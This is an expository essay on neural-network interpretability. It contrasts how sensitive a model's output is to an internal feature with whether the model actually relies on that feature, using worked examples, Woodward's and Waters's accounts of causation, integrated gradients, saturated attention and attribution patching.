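# Output sensitivity versus causal use: why what a model responds to differs from what it relies on

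## Responding to a feature and relying on it

A quantity inside a neural network can matter to the network's output in two senses, output sensitivity and causal use. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when someone perturbs the quantity, even if ordinary inputs never change it that way. Causal use is the part the quantity plays in producing the output on ordinary inputs, through the network's usual pathways. The two often go together, so it is easy to measure one and report the other. But an output can be very sensitive to a quantity that never varies in practice, and it can also depend on a quantity whose gradient is zero.

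The distinction matters most in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Modellers in biology and engineering use the word "sensitivity" somewhat differently. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (Qian and Mahdi, 2020) defines sensitivity analysis as the study of how uncertainty in a model's output divides among the sources of uncertainty in its inputs. Such analysis concerns how much each input contributes given how much it actually varies, so it is closer to causal use than to sensitivity in the sense above, although some of the field's methods simply compute derivatives.

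### Activations, features and gradients

Between its input and its output, a neural network computes a series of intermediate lists of numbers, called activations. A list of n numbers is a vector, a point in n-dimensional space. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, takes in text as small pieces called tokens and keeps one such vector for each token. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector alone. Neither block overwrites the vector. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write it, leaving out some normalisation steps, both blocks add to it:

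x′ = x + attention(x)
x_next = x′ + feedforward(x′)

This running total is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, whatever an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless something in between cancels it.

In mechanistic interpretability, "feature" usually means any meaningful piece of information that one can extract from the activations, according to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026). The sense that matters for causal use is a little narrower. In this sense, a feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. If a feature is a direction, there is a unit vector v such that the dot product ⟨z, v⟩ gives the amount of the feature in the activation z. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls the general idea the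 linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts combine by adding their vectors and that the length of a vector gives the intensity of the concept. The paper reports counterexamples to the strong version, on which all concepts work like this, but good support for a weak version, on which some do, and the weak version is enough here.

The gradient of an output with respect to an activation vector lists the rate at which the output changes as each coordinate changes. Its dot product with v is the rate of change along the feature. Where the output is itself a vector, the matrix of all these first derivatives is the Jacobian. Gradients are popular because they are cheap: one backward pass through the network scores every coordinate at once. They are also forecasts. If F is the output and o some internal quantity, then for a small step Δ

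F(o + Δ) − F(o) ≈ ∇F · Δ,

with an error that grows as the square of the step.

The alternative to forecasting is to make the change and look. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and lets everything downstream follow, and its effect is the output with the intervention minus the output without it. Three kinds come up constantly:

- Ablation removes a component, or replaces its value with zero, with an average or with its value on another input.
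- Activation patching takes an activation that one input produced and inserts it at the same place during a run on another input, as *MURANO* (2026) describes it.
- Steering adds a vector to the activations in order to change the model's behaviour.

All three test whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour "on a specified distribution", in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). A model's natural distribution is the set of inputs it ordinarily receives and the internal states those inputs produce. A vector with thousands of coordinates can take far more values than natural inputs give it, and the network produces an output for each of them.

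### Four combinations

A model can also represent something without basing its output on it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens résumés. Its activations may encode the applicant's gender without gender affecting its score. The score relies on gender if it would change when the applicant's gender changed and the rest of the résumé stayed the same.

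Changing the output by editing a feature does not by itself show that the network relies on that feature, because the edit can push the network towards an answer through a computation it would not otherwise have used. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) proposes a stricter condition. An edit counts as changing the state a model computes from only if a later computation uses the edited value as that state's meaning requires. For example, if the state is a running position and the next instruction is a move, the model should apply the move to the edited position.

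As a working definition, a model causally uses a feature on a given distribution when the feature's value on natural inputs helps produce the output through the network's usual computation. The most direct test is to replace that value with the feature's value on another natural input and see whether the output changes. A change in the output is more conclusive than no change, because when one component loses the information, another may supply it.

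Claims that a model responds to a feature or relies on it are only about the model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) treats an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output and keeps them formally separate from the real-world properties they record, so studying the algorithm doesn't require a causal theory of the world. A screener can rely on postcodes even if postcodes have no effect on how well people work.

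With sensitivity measured at a particular input and use measured over the natural distribution, there are four combinations.

| | Used on natural inputs | Unused on natural inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive** | A small change in the feature moves the output, and natural inputs do vary the feature. | A small change would move the output, but natural inputs never make that change. |
| **Insensitive** | The feature has already had its full effect, so a small change to it alters nothing. | Nothing in the output depends on the feature, however easy it is to read from the activations. |

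A gradient correctly indicates whether the model relies on a feature in the top left and bottom right cells, but is wrong in the other two. The top right cell holds unexercised directions and the bottom left holds saturated features, and real networks have both. Looking only at which features vary most doesn't help either, because a feature can vary a great deal and still belong in the bottom right cell. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) defines one matrix for how activations vary across contexts and another for how strongly the output responds to them, and points out that high variance implies neither high nor low sensitivity.

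### An example with three variables

Suppose that the last step of some network computes

y = 2·min(a, 1) + 10b + 0.1c,

where min(a, 1) is the smaller of a and 1. On natural inputs a is 0 or 3, equally often. The variable b is always 0. The variable c is +1 or −1, equally often and independently of a. So y takes just four values: −0.1 and 0.1 when a is 0, and 1.9 and 2.1 when a is 3.

On an input with a = 3 and c = +1, y is 2.1. The table shows the results of various measurements on this input, except in the last row, which shows how much each variable contributes to the variance of y over all natural inputs.

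| Measurement | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × the variable's standard deviation | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Change in y on setting the variable to zero | −2 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Change in y on setting it to its mean | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Change in y on giving it another input's value | −2 or 0 | 0 | −0.2 or 0 |
| Variance contributed | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The term 2·min(a, 1) is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so it always lies 1 away from its average and has a variance of 1. The term 0.1c always lies 0.1 from its average, so its variance is 0.01, and 10b is constant, so its variance is 0. Since y is the sum of these independent terms, its variance is the sum of theirs, 1.01, and a accounts for 99% of it. This share is a's main-effect Sobol' index. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures and their link with Sobol sensitivity indices* (2016) describes such indices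 as estimates of each input's individual contribution to the output's variance.

The gradient ranks the variables b, c, a. Their contributions rank them a, c, b.

The gradient of b correctly predicts that setting b to 0.5 raises y by 5, but b never changes this way in natural inputs. The gradient of a has a different problem. The term min(a, 1) rises until a reaches 1 and is flat after that, so its gradient at a = 3 is zero. For moving a from 3 to 0, the gradient predicts a change of 0 × (−3) = 0, but the true change is −2. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses min(a, 1), written another way, to show that a gradient can be zero even though the feature has changed the prediction.

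Two standard repairs each fix half of the problem. The first is to average the derivative over many points, as *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) recommends, because its value depends on where it is taken. The gradient with respect to a is 2 at a = 0, so its average over natural inputs is 1 and a no longer looks irrelevant, but b still ranks first, with 10. The second is to scale the derivative by how much the variable varies. Qian and Mahdi's index multiplies the derivative by the standard deviation of the input and divides it by the standard deviation of the output. This correctly gives b a score of zero. The score for a is 0 at one natural value and about 3 at the other, on a scale where 1 would mean that a explained all of the output's spread.

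Fel and colleagues prove that several measures of reliance on a direction are either all zero or all non-zero if two conditions hold: the output is a linear function of the activations plus a constant, and the activations vary along the direction. The measures include the gradient, the gradient times the feature's value, and the effects of adding noise, deleting the feature and swapping in another example's value. In the example, a fails the first condition because y is not linear in a, and b fails the second because it does not vary. Only c meets both conditions, and every measure in their list is correctly non-zero for c.

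### Used, compared with what?

Interventions can also be inconclusive, because two standard forms of ablation can disagree. Setting a to zero on the chosen input lowers y by 2, which looks like clear evidence that the model uses a. Replacing a with its mean changes nothing, because the mean is 1.5 and min(1.5, 1) is still 1. On inputs where a is 0, the results reverse: setting a to zero does nothing, while setting it to 1.5 raises y by 2. A researcher who ran mean ablation only on inputs where the feature was present would report that the model does not use a, even though a accounts for 99% of the model's output variance.

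The verdict is partly due to the choice of 1.5, a value that a never takes on natural inputs and that lies on the same flat stretch as 3. But even if we used only natural values, the verdict would still depend on which values we compared. Sharkey and colleagues describe patching activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". This can show which components matter for the answer being Rome rather than Paris, but not which ones matter for the answer being a city at all, since both prompts call for a city.

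The choice of comparison can also change how credit is divided between features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the product x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. If the comparison case sets both inputs to 0, a common method of dividing credit gives each input half. If it keeps x₁ at 1 and sets only x₂ to 0, the method gives all the credit to x₂. They regard both results as valid answers to different questions. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the second comparison uses an input that never occurs.

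Whether a model uses a feature is also ambiguous when the feature is constant. If b were always 1 instead of 0, it would add 10 to every output. Setting it to zero would then change y by −10, but b would still contribute nothing to the variance. It would help explain why outputs are as high as they are, but not why they differ from one another. The question "does the model use a?" therefore leaves out the inputs and the comparison. A fuller version is "does y depend, on these inputs, on a being 3 rather than 0?" Most disputes about use are easier to resolve when the question includes these details.

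### What goes wrong when the two are confused

Sharkey and colleagues count predicting, monitoring and modifying models among the goals of interpretability. The three-variable model is enough to show what goes wrong when we confuse responding to a feature with relying on it.

Any explanation of why y was 2.1 on one input and 0.1 on another has to mention a. Gradients taken at the first input would instead point to b, which was 0 both times. On familiar inputs, a is also enough to predict y, since the rule "about 2 when a is 3, about 0 when a is 0" is never off by more than 0.1. But if the inputs change and b begins to vary, a b value of 0.3 shifts y by 3, more than the whole range y covered before. Sensitivity is therefore the right measure when the concern is unfamiliar inputs or an adversary who constructs them.

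I expect the confusion to do the most harm when developers try to repair a model. In the résumé screener example, y is the score and a is the variable that carries the applicant's gender. Removing b changes nobody's score. A training penalty on the gradient along a is already zero for every applicant with a = 3. Adding 0.2 to b raises a score by 2, but doing this for everyone leaves the gap between the groups at 2 points. A developer could raise only the scores of applicants with a = 0, but would first have to sort people by gender. Fixing a at its mean of 1.5, the ablation that seemed to do nothing, closes the gap completely. It raises the score of every applicant whose a was 0, so a test limited to applicants with a = 3 would miss the effect.

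## What philosophers of causation say about potential and actual causes

The philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation centres on questions like whether an output depends on a feature being 3 rather than 0. *Making Things Happen* (2003) defends interventionism, the view that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. Statisticians and experimenters had long thought about causes this way, and Woodward made the idea precise by spelling out what "in the right way" means and separating several senses of "cause". In the broadest of these senses, a saturated feature and an unexercised direction are both causes of a network's output. Telling them apart takes further distinctions, most of which philosophers developed for cases involving genes, poisonings and firing squads.

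### What counts as an intervention

Falling air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and also brings storms, so low readings and storms go together. Pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl expresses the difference with a structural causal model, in which each variable has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes, plus an error term for whatever the model leaves out. To set X to x by an intervention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, is to delete X's own equation, write X = x in its place and leave all the other equations alone. Pearl's notation for this is do(X = x). If X is the barometer reading and Y is the storm, then

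P(Y | X = x) ≠ P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y).

Observing a low reading is evidence about the pressure. Making the reading low is not.

A trained network is already a structural equation model. Its weights define an equation for every activation, and these equations usually need no error terms once the input is fixed. Activation patching replaces one of the equations with a fixed value.

Philosophers worry about whether the interventions they appeal to are possible. For instance, there may be no physical process that could change the moon's pull on the tides without disturbing the tides in some other way. In a network, by contrast, anyone with access to the activations can overwrite them. The problem there is that so many interventions are possible that almost every internal quantity is a cause of something downstream.

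Woodward's own conditions are stricter about side effects. Van der Galiën (2018), in a critical study also called *Making Things Happen*, quotes them in full. In short, a variable I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if:

1. I causes X.
2. For some values of I, X depends on I alone and no longer on its other causes.
3. I affects Y only by way of X, if it affects Y at all.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route that bypasses X.

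A placebo effect breaks the rule that the intervention I must affect the outcome only through X. Handing out a pill may help patients because they expect it to, even if the drug does nothing. A similar problem can arise when X is one direction in a network's activations rather than the whole vector. Suppose the unit vectors for two features have a dot product of 0.3. Adding 5 units along one of them also raises the reading of the other by 1.5. If the output then changes, either feature could be responsible. The edit is therefore a valid intervention on the whole activation vector but not on the feature it targeted.

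The conditions use the word "cause", so they can't reduce causation to something else, as Woodward accepts. We can find out whether X causes Y by relying on other causal facts, such as how the intervention I is connected to X, without assuming anything about the link between X and Y. In a network, we can get many of those other facts from the wiring.

### Total, direct and contributing causes

X is a total cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability distribution of Y.

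X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed.

X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes runs from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y when the variables outside that chain stay fixed at some values.

Woodward needs more than one notion of cause because effects can cancel. If Y = X + Z and Z = −X, no intervention on X changes Y, so X isn't a total cause of Y. But if Z is held fixed, Y changes by the same amount as X, so X is a direct cause. Cancellation is easy in the residual stream because it is a sum, so a later layer can write the negative of a feature that an earlier layer wrote. If no other layer reads the feature in between, an experimenter who changes it will see no change in the output unless they hold that later layer's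 output fixed.

Awkwardly, if we leave Z out of the example's set of variables, the equation for Y becomes Y = X − X = 0, and X is no longer a cause of any kind. Van der Galiën quotes Woodward's conclusion that facts about what would change under which interventions are, in a sense, more basic than facts about what causes what. This applies to interpretability as well, since a report of the intervention, what it held fixed and what happened to the output remains useful even if readers disagree about the word "cause".

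All of these definitions require only that *some* intervention change Y. Woodward had good reason not to require that every intervention do so. A rotary switch might turn through 180 degrees, with its lamp off below 90 and on above it. Turning the switch from 30 to 60 degrees does nothing, yet the switch controls the lamp. A saturated feature is like this switch at 150 degrees. Small turns in either direction make no difference, so the gradient is zero, but turning the switch back below 90 would put the lamp out.

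The definition is also broad enough to include the unexercised direction, because some possible intervention along it would change the output. It doesn't require that any natural input ever make that change.

### A gradient is a fact about very small interventions

Gradients, like patching, can describe causation and not just correlation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the equation Y = aX + U, taken causally, means that an intervention that changes X by dx will change Y by a·dx. The coefficient a is the gradient of Y with respect to X.

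For equations that aren't linear, the effect of a change depends on the background, meaning the values of Y's other causes. The effect of moving X from x to x + h in background B is the difference

Y(do(X = x + h), B) − Y(do(X = x), B).

Dividing this by h and letting h shrink towards zero gives the derivative. The backward pass computes the derivative without running any interventions, but its value is still the limit of the results that interventions would give.

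A non-zero gradient is therefore enough to make X a total cause of Y, since a small enough change in X will change Y. X can still be a total cause when the gradient is zero, as the rotary switch shows, because the gradient only measures how Y responds to infinitesimal changes from x in one background.

Sensitivity and causal use differ in how far the intervention moves the variable, which two values it compares, and which population of inputs supplies the values and the background, not in whether the variable is a cause. With the switch at 150 degrees, turning it by 20 degrees doesn't affect the lamp, but turning it to 30 degrees changes whether the lamp is on. If nobody ever touches the switch, it doesn't explain why the lamp is on some evenings and off others. Woodward deliberately left room in his definitions for all of these claims to be true together.

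### Potential and actual difference-makers

The philosopher C. Kenneth Waters distinguished potential from actual causes in terms of populations. His *Causes that Make a Difference* (2007) starts from a puzzle that goes back to John Stuart Mill. An event has countless necessary conditions, so what, apart from our interests, justifies calling a few of them the causes and the rest background? Geneticists face this puzzle whenever they explain traits by genes, since the rest of the cell is just as necessary.

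Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, reconstructs Waters's distinction between potential and actual difference-makers. A potential difference-maker is anything that would change the effect if it changed. An actual difference-maker varies in a given population, and its variation accounts for actual variation in the effect. In classical experiments on eye colour in fruit flies, many things could have altered the colour, but only one gene varied among the flies in a way that mattered, and its differences fully explained the differences in colour.

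The distinction between actual and potential difference-makers is the closest in this literature to the one between causal use and sensitivity. A saturated feature that some natural inputs have and others lack is an actual difference-maker, even if its gradient is zero on every input that has it. A direction along which natural inputs don't vary is only a potential difference-maker, even if moving along it would change the output sharply.

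Waters's concept of an actual difference-maker is an imperfect fit because it covers only the differences between outputs, not their level. A constant feature that raises every output by the same amount therefore doesn't count as one.

A well-known objection is that somebody has to choose the population, whereas Waters wanted the privileged status of genes to be a fact about the world and not about biologists' interests. Waters foresaw this objection and replied that it "conflates the identification of a cause with the specification of an effect". We choose which effect to ask about based on our interests, but what causes that effect is a fact about the world.

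Northcott answers that choosing a population picks out an effect and also restricts the values that the candidate causes can take. In the fly example, having a certain protein available rather than lacking it would also make a difference to eye colour. The only reason the protein isn't an actual difference-maker is that none of these flies lacked it. In a different population, it could be one.

Northcott seems to be right, and the argument seriously weakens Waters's larger claim that causes are unequal in themselves. It is much less of a problem for interpretability, because Northcott agrees that once we have fixed a population and an effect, it is a matter of fact which causes are actual difference-makers. The claim "The model relies on this feature when it summarises English news articles" specifies its population, and an experiment could show it to be false. Without the "when" clause,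 the claim no longer specifies a population. This matters because a direction that doesn't vary across the test prompts may vary a great deal across real users' prompts, and it can then become an actual difference-maker without any change to the model's weights.

### Switches and dials

In later work on biology, Woodward described further ways causes differ. A causal relationship is stable to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change. It is proportional if changes in the cause correspond to changes in the effect and the description of the cause includes no irrelevant detail. It is specific, in one sense, if many possible states of the cause lead to many different states of the effect.

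Proportionality helps explain saturation. In a standard example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet chip. "The chip is scarlet" describes the cause too narrowly, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson chip. Similarly, if a feature has its full effect from 1 upwards, "the feature is at 3" is too narrow and "the feature is at least 1" is about right. The gradient at 3 is zero because a small change from 3 still leaves the feature at least 1, where the effect is the same.

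Stability doesn't distinguish our two cases. If the output is a sum of separate terms, the effects of the saturated feature and the unexercised direction both stay the same whatever values the other variables take.

A saturated feature works like a switch, with a few different effects at most, while an unexercised direction can work like a finely graded dial. Specificity therefore seems at first to favour the unexercised direction, which would be the wrong result if specificity measured importance.

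Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, identified what is missing: the specificity of a cause isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the cause's states. They proposed to measure it with information theory, as the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the resulting values of the effect:

I(do(X); Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | do(X)).

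Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A variable whose values y have probabilities p(y) has an entropy of −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). The formula above gives how much, on average, our uncertainty about Y falls when we learn what value someone has set X to. If X alone determines Y, no uncertainty remains, so the formula reduces to H(Y).

Two features, a switch and a dial, show how much the distribution matters. Each can be at setting 0, 1, 2 or 3. The switch produces one output at 0 and another at 1, 2 and 3. The dial produces a different output at each setting. On natural inputs, the switch is at 0 half the time and at 3 half the time, and the dial is always at 0.

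| Settings to which we set the feature, each equally often | Switch | Dial |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.81 bits | 2 bits |
| Only those that occur on natural inputs | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A natural setting and its neighbour (3 and 2 for the switch, 0 and 1 for the dial) | 0 bits | 1 bit |

If all four settings are equally likely, the switch gives one output a quarter of the time and the other three quarters of the time, so its entropy is ¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3), or about 0.81 bits. The dial has four equally likely outputs, so its entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Under the natural distribution, the switch ranks above the dial. The dial ranks first again in the bottom row, which compares a natural setting only with its neighbour and is the closest measure here to a gradient.

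The top row is useful for finding a control to steer the network, while explaining the network's ordinary behaviour requires the middle row. Scores under the natural distribution can also vary by degree. If 1% of natural inputs put the dial at 1, 1% at 2 and 1% at 3, the dial would score about 0.24 bits.

The interventions in the formula are essential. Simoes (2024) warns that ordinary mutual information can mislead anyone who interprets it causally, because hidden common causes or selection bias may have produced it. If low barometer readings always accompany storms, and each happens half the time, the two variables share one bit. If someone sets the needle at random, the shared information falls to zero. Similarly, a feature that is easy to read from a network's activations may share information with the output but have no effect on it. In 2023, Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen worked on a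 related measure for interpretable machine learning, "causal information gain", inspired by Griffiths and colleagues.

The measure is limited for networks because it measures how well the outputs distinguish the settings but ignores how far apart the outputs are. In the three-variable example, a and c each get exactly one bit under the natural distribution, although a accounts for 99% of the variance. Used alone, the measure would make a very small effect look as important as a large one.

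### Which cause acted this time?

We can also ask why a model gave a particular output on a particular input. Philosophers call the causation of a single event like this actual causation, or token causation. Waters uses "actual" in a different sense, since his actual difference-makers explain variation across a population. *Metaphysics of Causation*, a survey of the main theories, lists actual cause alongside total, contributing and direct cause as a distinct and useful concept.

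The obvious test for a cause, whether the event would still have happened without it, fails in cases of preemption, where one cause produces the event before a backup cause can. For example, someone poisons the water in a desert traveller's canteen, and then someone else makes a hole in it. The water drains away and the traveller dies of thirst. Without the hole, the traveller would have died of poisoning, so the hole fails the test even though it caused the death.

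Woodward's first definition of actual causation deals with this by holding other causes fixed. X's actual value is an actual cause of Y's actual value if, along some route from X to Y, some intervention on X would change Y while Y's direct causes off that route stay at their actual values. The traveller swallowed no cyanide. If we hold that fixed and remove the hole, the traveller lives, so the hole was an actual cause. If we remove the poison instead, the traveller still dies of dehydration, so the poison was not.

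Geneticists run experiments with this structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which one gene complex produces a trait and a second, normally inactive complex takes over if the first stops working. Disabling only the first complex therefore leaves the trait in place. An experimenter can see the first complex's effect by keeping the second inactive while varying the first. Researchers have found such backups in language models too.

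Overdetermination is harder for the definition above to handle. Suppose two marksmen shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal. If we hold one shot at its actual value, removing the other changes nothing, so by that definition neither shot caused the death. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, and Pearl with the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, fixed this by letting the other variables take values they didn't actually have, provided the effect stays the same. We may suppose that the second marksman held fire, because the prisoner still dies. The first shot then determines whether the prisoner lives, so it counts as a cause, and by the same reasoning so does the second. Van der Galiën notes that some people find this result counterintuitive, and that in such cases Woodward would rather rely on the pattern of dependence than on intuition.

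Two features can saturate an output together in just this way. Let

y = min(p + q, 1),

with p and q both equal to 1. Both gradients are zero, and removing either feature leaves y at 1. But if we set q to 0, y is still 1, and removing p then brings it down to 0. By the repaired definition, each feature is an actual cause of the output.

Suppose now that natural inputs have either both features or neither, equally often. An easier experiment is to start from an input with neither and add p alone, which changes the output from 0 to 1. A researcher who only removed features would miss this effect. The information measure also reflects the overlap. Setting p to 0 or 1 at random while q varies naturally gives about 0.31 bits about y, whereas setting both features together gives a full bit.

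The repair also counts some things as causes that most people would reject. Gallow, in *A Model-Invariant Theory of Singular Causation*, points out that the equations and values that describe overdetermination can also describe bogus prevention, as when a bodyguard slips an antidote into a drink that nobody has poisoned. The drinker survives if there is an antidote or if there is no poison, and both conditions hold, just as the prisoner dies if either marksman shoots, and both do. The repair therefore lets us suppose that there was poison, because the antidote would have kept the drinker alive. On that supposition the drinker would have died without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival even though the drinker was never in danger.

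Since the equations are identical, something else has to distinguish the cases. One solution is to let a variable change from its actual value only to a value that is at least as normal, or "default". Not shooting is a reasonable default for a marksman, but being poisoned is not a reasonable default for a drink.

An account of causation in networks badly needs some such restriction, because without it every direction to which the output is sensitive would count as a cause of every output. An unexercised direction may have a value of 0 on the current input, but moving it would change the output, so by Woodward's first definition its being 0 is an actual cause of the output. In roughly the same sense, the lack of an earthquake this morning caused the trains to run on time.

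Woodward's own remedy was to ask which possibilities we take seriously. Suppose a fielder catches a cricket ball that was heading for a brick wall with a window behind it. The catch saved the window only if we take seriously the possibility that the ball would have got past the wall, and Woodward thinks we shouldn't. How seriously we take a possibility is a matter of degree, and depends partly on probability and partly on expectations and customs. Woodward admits that this makes causal judgements somewhat subjective, though the underlying facts about what would happen are not.

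For a network, the natural distribution can largely determine which possibilities are too remote to matter. If no natural input ever moves the activations a certain way, that possibility is about as remote as the ball passing through the wall. Defaults are harder to identify. We can easily say what a marksman normally does, but we can't tell from a network's equations which of the usual replacement values in an ablation is the activation's default.

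### Models that agree until someone intervenes

Two systems of equations can imply the same correlations but different effects of interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Y = aX + U. In one system, Z depends on both X and Y. The other substitutes the equation for Y into the equation for Z, so that Z depends on X alone. Both systems fit any data on X, Y and Z equally well, but only the first implies that setting Y would change Z.

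Trained networks can raise the same problem. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, on 60,000 images of three-digit numbers in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers disagreed with shape-based labels 26% of the time, exactly as often as colour-based labels did. More images of the original kind could not have exposed this. The paper proves that if the natural data never include certain combinations of values, no amount of such data can determine how a system behaves under interventions that produce those combinations.

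Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a method for telling such models apart. They start with candidate models that fit the observations and look for an intervention for which the candidates predict different results. They run it on the real network, discard the candidates whose predictions were wrong, and repeat until no intervention within a set limit could separate the remaining candidates. The limit applies to a score that depends on which variables an intervention moves from their observed values, so it makes explicit how far from the observed case a claim extends. For the digit networks, the candidates were causal abstractions, which are simpler causal models whose behaviour under intervention is supposed to match the network's, and the process took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

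The resulting guarantee depends on the true model being among the candidates. When a network bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, the guarantees for interventions on that unit could fail without warning. Twenty random checks exposed 69% of the failed guarantees. Even a flawless intervention can therefore lead to a false conclusion if every hypothesis being tested is wrong about the network's pathways.

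"The network's usual computation" here means the pathways that run on natural inputs and the difference they make there. A network that identifies digits by the colour of their ink therefore uses colour, even if its developers wanted it to use shape. Calling a feature used in this sense doesn't require a view about what the network is for. Function is often understood more narrowly, as when we say that a heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound, though it does both. Someone could define a richer notion of function for networks from the fact that training favoured whatever reduced the error. But a claim about that kind of function would be partly about the network's history, so experiments on the finished network could not establish it by themselves.

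## Comparing derivatives with full replacements: features that matter at zero gradient

The most direct test of causal use is to replace a feature's value with its value on another natural input, but this takes a separate run of the network for every feature and every pair of inputs. Researchers therefore often estimate the result from gradients. The estimate can be very inaccurate when a feature is saturated.

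The standard small example is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Once x passes 1, the quantity 1 − x is negative and ReLU turns it into 0, so this is min(x, 1) again, built from a part that real networks contain.

At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though moving x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0. At x = 0 the gradient is 1, which predicts that moving x to 2 would raise f by 2, twice the true amount.

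The gradient can miss a switched-off feature in the same way. The function log(1 + eˣ) is a smooth version of ReLU. At x = −8 its slope is about 0.0003, so the gradient predicts that moving x to 8 would raise the output by about 0.005, but the true rise is 8. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use this kind of function to argue that gradient methods can miss the influence of words on a language model's output.

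### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Two remedies from 2017 compare the input with a reference point, or baseline, instead of looking only at its immediate surroundings. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Their method moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x′ to its actual value x and averages the gradient along the way. Feature i gets the score

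IG_i = (x_i − x_i′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In our example, the path runs from the baseline of 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its average is ½. The score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the increase in f.

Software approximates the integral with a finite number of points. Five evenly spaced points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, have gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the score is 0.8. With fifty points, the score is 0.96.

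The exact scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. If only one feature changes along the path, its score therefore equals the change in output from replacing that feature with its baseline value, with the sign reversed.

The other remedy, DeepLIFT by Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces the slope at a point with the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference. Here that ratio is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change in x gives 1 again. Sarpong and Commey note that one version of DeepLIFT converges to integrated gradients as the increments in the input become small.

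### Saturated attention

Transformers contain a natural source of saturation in their attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. A head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can attend to. The dot product of the query with a key is that key's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With only two keys whose scores differ by g, the weight on the first is

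w = 1/(1 + e^(−g)),

and its slope with respect to g is w(1 − w).

If g is 8, the weight is about 0.9997 and the slope about 0.0003. Suppose that on another prompt the gap is reversed, so that g is −8. The head then attends almost entirely to the other key, and w falls by about 0.999. Estimates of this change vary enormously:

| Method | Estimated change in w |
|---|---|
| Gradient at g = 8 | −0.005 |
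| The same, plus a correction for curvature at g = 8 | −0.048 |
| One gradient halfway along, at g = 0 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients with ten points | −0.999 |
| Actual change | −0.999 |

The curvature correction adds half the second derivative times the square of the change in g. It helps little because the curve at g = 8 is almost straight as well as almost flat. The halfway gradient overestimates the change because it applies the steepest slope of the curve to the whole distance, so the predicted change is larger than is possible for a weight between 0 and 1.

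*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a small attention weight α becomes large only once the score has shifted by about log(1/α). The second key's weight is 0.0003, so the score would have to shift by about 8 for both keys to get equal weight.

Averaging gradients over natural inputs fails here. If g is always 8 or −8, the slope is 0.0003 on every input, so the average is also 0.0003. An averaged Jacobian has the same problem. Averaging worked for the saturated variable in the three-variable example because half the inputs lay on a slope. Integrated gradients works here because its path crosses the steep middle of the curve, where no natural input lies.

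### Attribution patching

Attribution patching is the use of gradients to forecast the results of activation patching. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, proposed it under that name for language models. Let n(clean) be a component's activation on the prompt of interest and n(other) its activation on a contrasting prompt. The estimated effect of patching the second into the first run is

(n(other) − n(clean)) · ∇L,

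where L is some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and the gradient is taken with respect to the activation during the clean run.

Attribution patching is appealing because it is fast. It scores every component with two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas patching takes one forward pass per component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has about 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch.

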